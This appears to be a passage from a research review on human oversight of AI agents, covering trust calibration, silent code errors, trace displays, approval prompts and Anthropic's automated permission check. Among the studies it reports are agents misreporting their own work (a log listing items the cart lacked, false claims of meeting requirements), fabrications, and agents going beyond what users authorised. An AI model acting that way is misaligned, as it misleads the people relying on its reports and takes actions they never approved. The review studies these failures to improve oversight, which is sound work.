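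One visible failure among the 20 tasks would double the estimated chance of failure on the next task, to about 9%, and raise the 95% limit to about 22%. The user should take that seriously, but she may make mistakes just as often when she does such tasks herself. Many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err, and people who do this can end up relying on something worse.

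The calculation also assumes the tasks are alike. The traveller learns little from twenty simple return flights about how the agent would handle a trip on separate tickets, and a record from before a model update may not apply afterwards. First impressions can also persist after the evidence changes. Pochampally and colleagues cite research in which people changed their expectations of a multi-purpose AI only cautiously from one task to the next, so early experiences had a disproportionate effect on what they delegated later. A lucky first week could therefore keep someone's trust too high for months.

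### Silent errors in code

How many failures a user notices depends partly on how well she checks. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote code directly into their file. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious error that made the automatic checks fail and a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent error that the checks missed.

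Participants could hand in their code only after it passed the checks. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, so they had much more evidence than the result alone.

One task was to work out what each gym member owed. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it.

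Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. They handed in faulty code in the other 43, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error.

Most people did check. The researchers recorded how far they got.

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
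|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test run | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two errors without going through all these steps. The largest drop came at the second step, where people reran the supplied example or just asked the agent to check its work. In five cases they had the evidence on the screen and misread it.

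People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the error (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had fixed the error than their confidence was. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent error and missed the other, thoroughness ratings were 0.93 points higher for the task where they fixed it.

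Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round of three tasks. The researchers then showed them their results, and they fixed 18 of 35 in the second round. They were no more likely to check this time, but their checks were better targeted.

If users catch 39% of silent errors, finding none in 20 tasks is still consistent with a silent error rate of about 35%. The 39% figure depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the refund errors, but only 8% of those in a task about overlapping gym classes. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

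### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected an obvious error to make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A single success could be enough to make people less careful again.

The groups were very small. The 24 cases came from 12 people and the 11 cases from six. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.046) and remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

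Other figures weaken the idea that the obvious error made people vigilant. Participants fixed 39% of the silent errors that came before the obvious error in the same round, and 40% of those that came after it. The 50% rate immediately after the obvious error is therefore only a little better than usual, and most of the contrast comes from the six people who did badly. The 39% is also an imperfect baseline, because half of those cases came in the second round, after participants had encountered an obvious error in the first.

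The published counts also add up to 13 successes out of 35 (12 plus 1), or 37%, but the paper reports 40%, which would be 14. One more success would make little difference in the larger group but would double the total in the smaller one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, which seems right.

People who can't judge an agent's code have to rely on whether it works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, describes one who released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month before. After reviewing every line, the developer said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and trusted their reports more when they agreed. This check is sensible if the agents make different mistakes, but two agents built on similar models may well make the same one.

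### The case for judging by results

Economists have studied a similar problem with human agents. An employer sees what a salesperson sells but not how hard the salesperson works, and sales also depend on luck. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, showed that other information, even if imperfect, is valuable for setting pay if it reveals something about the salesperson's conduct that the sales don't, and worthless otherwise.

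The same reasoning applies to a booking agent. Suppose a careful agent finds a good fare 90% of the time and a careless one 70% of the time, and the traveller thinks hers is equally likely to be either. One good fare raises the chance that it is careful only to 56%. Now suppose she also learns that it compared at least five flights, which careful agents do 95% of the time and careless ones 20%. If, within each type of agent, making that comparison is unrelated to finding a good fare, the chance rises to 86%. If she had instead seen only a polite confirmation, which either agent would send, the chance would have stayed at 56%.

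Holmström's result doesn't account for the effort of obtaining the information, and that effort is the best argument for judging by results. Studying how the agent searched takes time, and the traveller would also need to know what a good search looks like. If she doesn't, she might mark the agent down for using an unfamiliar method that works better than hers. A record of its steps could also be misleading, whereas a ticket for the right day is hard to fake. Baron and Hershey make a related point about people, that outcomes are especially useful evidence when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators.

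But in its basic form, the theory assumes that the employer cares about how the work was done only because it affects the result. Users also care about the process itself. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study, for example, cared that the agent had sent an email without showing it to them first, and a good reply from the professor would not have changed that.

### When results are enough

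Results are a good basis for trust when they are frequent, arrive quickly, are easy to check and clearly depend on what the agent did. The café manager's croissant orders nearly meet these conditions. She gets a result every day, by the next evening, and only has to count what is left. She also sees the size of each error, which is far more informative than whether the agent succeeded or failed. Two weeks of orders from each of two agents would usually be enough to distinguish one with a typical error of 5 croissants from one with a typical error of 10.

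Even so, she can't fully judge the agent by its results. If the croissants sell out, she knows the order was too small but not by how much. If a street festival caused the shortage, she shouldn't blame the agent unless it could have known about the festival.

The same booking can meet these conditions in one respect but not in another. The traveller can judge from results whether the agent gets dates right, but not whether it finds good fares, because she doesn't see the fares it missed and a few trips a year are too few to judge by anyway. For an agent that manages retirement savings, the results take decades and depend mostly on the markets. An agent's faulty billing code may pass every check until the first customer asks for a refund. By then, other people may have changed the program, and nobody may remember which part the agent wrote.

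When results alone aren't enough to judge an agent, an evaluator can also score its conduct, and one reason to do so is to predict how it will perform next time. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) studied agents that can look up information during a test and may come across the answer. It compared runs in which the correct answer was available with runs in which a wrong answer replaced it. In one set of tests, scores were 19 to 26 percentage points higher with the correct answer, so part of the agents' success depended on finding it. A user who only wants the right figure for her tax return may not mind where the agent got it, but the agent's success would be a poor guide to how it would handle a question whose answer nobody has published.

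The other reason is that users care about conduct for its own sake. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that the developers of an agent called Fo wrote for agents that run errands. In this test, an agent loses trust if it emails someone the user hasn't approved, spends past a limit, repeats a private detail to a group, or keeps asking for permission after the user has clearly said yes. The developers score trust and completion on the same runs because an agent could otherwise improve one at the expense of the other, for example by ignoring spending limits to complete more errands.

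Fo completed 71% of the errands and kept the user's trust in 94% of the runs that contained a trap. The underlying models without Fo's software completed 50% to 64% of the errands and kept the user's trust in 59% to 75% of the runs with traps. Even the best of these models broke the user's trust in a quarter of those runs, and a user who looked only at finished errands might never notice. Fo's advantage may be smaller on a test that its own developers didn't write.

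## Do people catch an agent's mistakes when they can watch its steps?

In the best-controlled experiment on this question, people who had a record of an agent's steps still accepted almost half of the wrong answers. A better display of the record helped them work a little faster, but it didn't help them find more errors, and it made them surer of the wrong answers they accepted.

### What the user sees

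Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research interface for an agent that works in a web browser. As Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, the agent first proposes a plan, which the user can edit. One panel then shows the steps of the plan, a line for each action, and a short summary of each group of actions. The other panel shows the browser live and stores screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. Finally, the agent writes an answer with a summary of how it reached it.

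Commercial agents have combined the same parts differently. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) describes two. In Manus, a chat that logged every action filled about 40% of the screen, and a view of the agent's computer filled another 40%, with a dial for replaying what the agent had done. OpenAI's Operator, later merged into ChatGPT, showed a small picture of the browser inside the chat, and the user could enlarge it to nearly three quarters of the screen.

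In all three, the user can take over the browser, click or type, and hand control back, or send the agent a correction through the chat. VibeTrace, a tool for programmers described in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), also draws the agent's run as a diagram and lets the user start a new branch from an earlier step. One user went back and reminded the agent to settle the design details before building anything. On the new branch, the agent asked him about them.

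### Three studies of Magentic-UI

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents. In the first study, participants gave an agent, Magentic-UI, three tasks at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save in a year with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among the attempts that finished, the person and agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

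Most of the mistakes were small. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two. Participants also didn't always act on the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

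The second study tested whether a summary would help. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers with three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A short text with citations linked each claim to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could always open the full trace.

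| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the specification, but each summary came with its own three questions, so the questions for the specification may have been easier. People also spent over two minutes longer on the specification and went back to the full trace more often, which could explain some of the errors they found.

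### Why a reasonable process misled people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one. Participants caught the smallest share of errors with the flowchart, which emphasized the process most.

Looking at the process does help people notice a missing step. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the outline showed that the agent had never checked whether a place's reviewers had children, which the question required. But if an agent opens the right page and misreads it, the outline looks the same as it would for a correct answer.

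A sensible-looking process should reassure the user less if wrong answers often come from one too. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process then raises the chance that the answer is right only from 50% to 53%. Current agents nearly always produce a plausible plan, so a user who approves of the plan has learned very little about whether the answer is right.

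Participants also saw the presence of evidence as a reason to believe the answer, sometimes without opening all the screenshots. In the third study, they tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

### Faster checking and more confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace, so that clicking a requirement or an assumption highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes for each answer.

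| | Ordinary display | Redesigned display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time per answer, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time per answer, when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

When people found an error, they took 41 seconds less on average with the redesigned display. Hedges' g divides this difference by the standard deviation and corrects for small samples. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is about 0.67 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The minus sign means less time. By the usual rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

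The redesign helped people find errors even less than a reader might infer from the 0.18. Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy differed only because they rejected two right answers when using the ordinary display.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary display, people who had missed an error were much less confident (3.64) than people who had rightly accepted a correct answer (5.05). That doubt was useful because it might have led a user to look again before paying for something. With the redesigned display, the two figures were 4.82 and 4.71, so people who had missed an error were no longer less confident.

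The green check marks beside the requirements may be partly to blame, as the researchers suggest. They ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if the claim was false, so the display repeated some of the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form. A second program that tested each requirement independently might avoid this, if it didn't make the same mistakes.

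With 12 people, all of these estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on time to find an error runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the redesign may not have saved any time. The interval for the effect on confidence after a missed error runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

People in the second and third studies saw only finished work, but someone who watches the agent live could in principle stop it before a mistake takes effect. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people oversee Operator on mock shopping, social media and video sites. Each site contained one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates its users, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Every participant did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on eight others by watching recordings, which they could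 pause. They skipped the task if they objected to what Operator was doing.

Overseers avoided the pre-ticked box in 80% of cases, while people working alone avoided it in 33%. For a confusingly worded checkbox, the figures were 82% and 45%. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but that count includes four in which everyone avoided the trick, whether overseeing or working alone. Overseers did better in ten tasks and worse in two.

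It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the overseers. When the researchers ran Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People overseeing it avoided the dark patterns 98% of the time on average in those 11 tasks, but they may have had little to do. In the other five, they avoided them 54% of the time, which is still better than the 33% for people doing the same five tasks alone.

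Overseers often avoided a trick without recognising it. They gave up on the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting the terms without scrolling through them. This counted as a success in the experiment, but in ordinary use the user would still need the task done.

People also looked at less when they watched the agent. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, they said no 66% of the time when overseeing the agent and 59% of the time when working alone. The gap is small, but their comments are consistent with it. One participant said of the products that the agent hadn't clicked, "I did not even see other ones." A flight adviser that lists eleven options keeps them all in view, whereas a live browser shows only the page the agent has chosen. Eight participants described switching between the agent's text and its browser, and 13 said they had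 to guess the reasons for its actions.

The recordings simplified the job in some ways, because people didn't have to wait for the agent or do other work at the same time. But they also couldn't take over the browser.

### Interrupting and taking over

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Apple researchers Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) let people interrupt a simulated agent as it worked. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, twenty employees of a large technology company typed requests for a holiday-rental or shopping site, and a hidden researcher in another room posed as the agent and carried out the requests with a cursor that participants could see. In one task, the agent got stuck in a loop because the option the user wanted wasn't available. In another, it selected the wrong option and carried on as normal.

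Many participants pressed the interrupt button when the agent looped or made a mistake, usually to give it a new command. They liked being able to see every action. But they generally agreed that they wouldn't watch closely in real life, because an agent they had to watch would save them little time or energy. One pointed out that an interrupt button isn't enough for a user who isn't watching the screen.

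Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study asked for progress updates, a short summary at the end, more detail on request, and a way to return to an earlier step. They also wanted the agent to notify them of problems, which it can do only if it recognises them. In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the agents had evidence of the error but did not act on it. Cheng and colleagues analysed what participants said, so their study is better evidence of what people want from an agent than of how often they would catch its mistakes.

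First-time users had more basic difficulties. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people who had never used an agent try two tasks each with Operator or Manus, such as planning a three-day holiday or making slides for a talk. Fourteen ran into at least one technical error. Operator often froze without showing a message, and many of its users didn't realise anything had gone wrong. People blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves, and the interviewer had to step in.

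The "Take Over" button caused confusion too. When Operator prompted people to take over and sign in to Google Slides, one user thought they had to make the slides themselves. Another participant said, "You're throwing the job back at me." Manus logged its actions faster than anyone could read, which one person called "non-stop spewing". Some users ignored the log and waited for the result. Others enjoyed following the agent's reasoning but couldn't pick out the important steps among the lines about scrolling and clicking.

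Even so, most combinations of task and agent scored "good" or better on a standard usability questionnaire. Novelty may explain some of these high scores. People can find an agent pleasant to use without being able to tell when it has failed.

### How developers oversee their agents

Programmers have had the most practice with agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. The developers did most of their oversight before the agent started and after it finished.

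Before the agent started work, the developers wrote standing instructions, listed what it must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They split large jobs into small pieces they could test separately. One developer sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code himself when the agent's plan kept failing to address the main issue.

Participants seldom watched the agent while it worked. Most looked at its reasoning only when something prompted them to, and they noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Stepping in didn't always help. One developer found that the agent wouldn't get back on track after being redirected, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

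Reviewing the finished code was the hardest part. One developer compared it to reading somebody else's handwriting. If the agent then fixed a problem, the developer had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. Some developers read every line of code meant for a larger system, but several were far less strict with prototypes.

To save time, the developers relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, a mistake similar to that of Magentic-UI's users, who accepted an answer because the steps looked sensible. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which fails whenever the tests miss a silent error. They skimmed the output for anything odd. They also trusted the agent without checking its work on subjects they didn't know, where they were least able to notice a problem any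 other way.

The researchers defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which they probably are for small, easily reversed changes. The interviews can't show how many errors the developers missed. The developers may not know either, since Dissanayake and colleagues found in a preliminary study of 12 people that users often didn't notice their own lapses in oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made watching less necessary.

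### Why a trace is harder to check than a recommendation

The most obvious difference is that people have more to check when an agent acts than when a system advises. A traveller can check the day, price and connection of a recommended flight in under a minute. If an agent took 40 steps to book that flight and she spends 15 seconds on each, reading the trace takes ten minutes, perhaps longer than finding a flight herself. A summary is quicker to read but leaves out the details that contain many of the errors.

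A user checking a recommendation also has one place to look for an error, whereas an error can enter a trace at any step. Wang and colleagues looked at 44 failed runs in which the agents' own checking had gone wrong. Sixteen began with a bad decision, another 16 with a fabrication, and the rest with garbled handovers, misread information or poor instructions. The step that people picked out as decisive often came after the false belief had first entered a plan. A user who corrects the step where things visibly went wrong may therefore leave the cause in place.

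Some errors are assumptions that never appear as a step. The aquarium charged Washington residents a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. Prices also varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. An AI that only advises can make hidden assumptions too, but its user still has to buy the tickets and may see the residents' price while doing so.

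Participants in the later studies praised the list of assumptions for this reason. One liked seeing what else would have been possible, because citations had kept their attention on the steps the agent had taken. However, the researchers wrote the lists by hand, and an agent writing its own can include only the assumptions it recognises.

Delay also makes checking harder. People usually read a recommendation when they are about to decide, with the problem fresh in their minds. An agent may finish long after its user has turned to something else. Eight of the 12 people in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to do other work while it ran, mainly because it was slow. One of the others found it hard to go back to a run after missing the moment to check it. Operators of older automation also checked less when other tasks competed for their attention, so this problem isn't unique to language models.

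Finally, people change their minds about what they want while the agent is working. Participants added dishes after seeing the menu or asked for a different format once they had the result. One got five of the six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". That may have been a sensible judgement, but people who set their standard after seeing the result can easily lower it to fit what the agent produced, and an observer can't tell whether they have. Researchers could ask people to write down their requirements before the agent starts and then record which ones they drop.

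### Newer displays and stronger models

Research from the second half of 2026 has mostly tested better ways to present a trace. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that eight people answered questions about an agent's run in 90 seconds with a new display, instead of 145. But they knew from the questions what to look for, while a user checking for mistakes doesn't know whether there are any.

VibeTrace marks errors on its diagram. One user clicked through them and found that a search tool had hit its usage limit, a command was too long and a request was invalid. The software had registered all three as failures, but it would not mark an error such as an agent misreading a price. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a similar limit in its review of earlier work. A comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents found that the method affected how many problematic actions people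 were exposed to more than how well they could correct them.

People may get better at spotting a kind of failure after encountering it. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who had encountered a kind of failure rated it as more noticeable than people who thought it plausible but had never encountered it. But people can report encountering a failure only if they noticed it, so those who reported one would rate that kind of failure as noticeable even if they had learned nothing from it.

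None of these studies repeats the Magentic-UI experiment with a newer model, and some of the older results probably no longer hold. The second study used answers from GPT-4o and the third used answers from GPT-5, both well behind current models. Ten wrong answers in twelve attempts doesn't show how often today's agents would fail at such a task. Frozen screens, endless loops and failures to scroll down the page should also be rarer, as should the delays that led people to do something else. Developers now give agents much longer jobs than they did in mid-2025, which makes watching less practical and leaves more to review at the end.

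The difficulty of spotting a plausible mistake depends less on the model. In the October 2026 experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 39% of silent errors in code. The researchers had planted those errors, so a stronger agent would not have changed the result.

As models improve, people also have to spend longer checking to catch each error. In the third Magentic-UI study, where half the answers were wrong, people with the redesigned display spent roughly 14 minutes checking for every error they caught. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had checked just as well, catching each error would have taken about 136 minutes.

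## Does asking for approval give the user a real decision?

An agent that asks for approval before acting resembles an adviser, but users make a real decision when they approve a proposal only if they would have rejected a bad one. Researchers have tested this by showing people plans and single actions with known flaws. People accepted between a quarter and almost nine tenths of these flawed proposals, depending on the experiment.

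### An experiment with editable plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, changing an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried out each step in a simulated environment, so no real money moved.

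The experiment used a 2×2 design, varying whether participants could edit the agent's plan and whether they controlled its execution. Those who controlled execution could approve each action, comment on it or replace it with their own. Each of the four groups had about 60 people. Three of the agent's plans were correct, and the other three (for the currency, the credit card and the repair) were flawed.

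Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. He and colleagues compared the answers with experts' ratings of the plans, on a scale from 1 to 5:

calibrated trust = 1 if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated below 5, and 0 otherwise

They scored trust in the execution the same way, using whether the result was correct.

| | Agent works alone | Person controls actions | Person edits plan | Person does both |
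|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct results | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involving people didn't significantly improve their calibrated trust or the share of correct results. Calibrated trust in the execution was roughly 0.65 in every group.

Someone who trusted all six original plans would score 0.5, and many participants came close to doing that. Judging from the published averages, people who couldn't edit the plans trusted 87% of the correct ones and 87% of the flawed ones.

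Most participants stepped in when they could. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who controlled execution changed at least one action. Whether this helped depended on the task. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so the agent never succeeded with the original plan. Editing raised its success rate to between 10% and 13%. The alarm plan was already correct, and editing lowered the success rate from about 92% to just under 80%. The plan for Japan was also correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who controlled the agent's actions got a correct result in over 20% of cases, compared with about 5% for those who didn't.

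Participants deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. Since plans lost marks for missing details, deleting steps to simplify them may explain some of the drop in their scores.

### Why flawed plans looked right

The plans were numbered, clearly written and covered most of what the task required. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Comparing a plan with the request is a good way to find omissions, but the currency plan included both transactions and made sense as instructions to a person. Participants could spot its flaw only if they remembered a rule from the tutorial about how the software handled steps. To help users see what a plan would make the agent do, He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step.

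A plan also leaves many choices open. A traveller who approves "find a morning flight, then pay" has not approved a date, a fare or an airport. In the 717 cases where the plan had the top rating, about a third of the results were still wrong, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

The calibrated-trust score also has a weakness, because people were asked about the outcome but scored on whether the plan was correct. Working alone, the agent got the right result 78% of the time with the credit card plan, which counted as flawed, and only 6% of the time with the Japan plan, which counted as correct. Someone who trusted the first plan and distrusted the second would have predicted the outcomes well but scored zero on both. The currency plan is clearer evidence of misplaced trust, because it never worked without editing, yet at least 80% of people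 who couldn't edit it trusted it.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents. A current model would rarely fail to produce a valid action. Its plans would also look at least as sensible, so people may find the remaining flaws no easier to spot.

### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

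A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 3% of commands are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, and so does someone who rejects 3% at random. The gap in approval rates between prompts and plans is more informative, because it shows that the same kind of user does object to some requests.

One reason may be that users care more about the decisions in a plan. They make most of the decisions about what to build and leave most decisions about how to build it to the agent, so a prompt to approve a command often concerns something they never meant to decide. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started building.

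*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval designs in use and finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information. The most common prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and linked 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the file contains. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, the user had switched on automatic approval.

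The 39% still isn't evidence that programmers catch errors in plans. They may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or want something added. The people in He and colleagues' experiment had no such reasons, since the researchers had assigned the tasks and the trip to Japan was hypothetical. The two results are therefore compatible, because people may be good at recognising a plan they don't want but poor at noticing that a plan won't work.

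### A dangerous command among routine ones

To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the real one in one prompt. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

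Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The stop rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The check blocked 800 commands testers had approved, while testers blocked six the check had allowed.

Fatigue accounts for few of the misses, even if the fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue. If all the testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved roughly 870. Most testers were approving dangerous commands before the session could have tired them, though they may have brought the habit from earlier work.

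The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own work to lose, so some may have read the dangerous command and approved it anyway. Programmers working on their own projects would probably do better, though the experiment can't show by how much. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers stopped harmless commands, or whether it chose at random when the dangerous one appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways, such as clicking faster. The company was also explaining a change to its own product, which gave it a reason to want to find that prompts work badly.

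People did better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, each described in plain language. Those who had to approve each action let through 40% of the ones that went beyond the task. They distinguished between these actions, with 88% approving a call to the airport to confirm a flight and 21% approving a public post that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals were reasonable, because a user who understands that the agent will phone the airport if allowed, and likes the idea, has authorised the call.

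Other approvals are harder to explain that way. A second group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 133 of 199, including 24 of the 56 that they had earlier said the agent should never take. The details may have changed their minds, or it may be easier to refuse something in general than when a prompt appears. Participants felt equally in control whichever system they used, including the one that allowed the most unrequested actions.

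### What a prompt would have to show

Sometimes an approval request doesn't show what makes the action wrong, so reading it carefully doesn't help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has filled the file with individual invoices.

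The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 such requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Four groups of 20 saw different prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
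| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, the prompt repeated the user's instruction and stated that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, but left the user to notice the conflict. Compared with the short description, this version more than halved the share of forbidden actions that people approved, while approvals of permitted actions fell by only six points. Most of the benefit came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse).

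These volunteers had good reason to be alert, because half of the requests were bad. In ordinary use, almost all requests are fine, and reading 100 of them carefully, at 33 seconds each, would take 55 minutes. That is a lot to ask of someone who is using an agent to save time. One programmer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that constant requests defeat the purpose when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

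### The check that replaced most prompts

Anthropic responded by making the automated check the default in Claude Code. In October 2026, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on several paid plans.

Anthropic explains how the check works in Claude Code. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. A separate model reviews riskier actions, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reviews them again. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

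When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, the check treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

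Anthropic wrote that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The case for the check depends on how few people review carefully, which makes the experiment with the testers important.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their mode and may have used the two modes for different jobs.

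### How supervision changes with experience

Many users had given up on prompts before the default changed. The rise in sessions without any approvals, from about 20% among new users to over 40% by 750 sessions, comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as does the rise in interruptions from 5% to about 9% of turns. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

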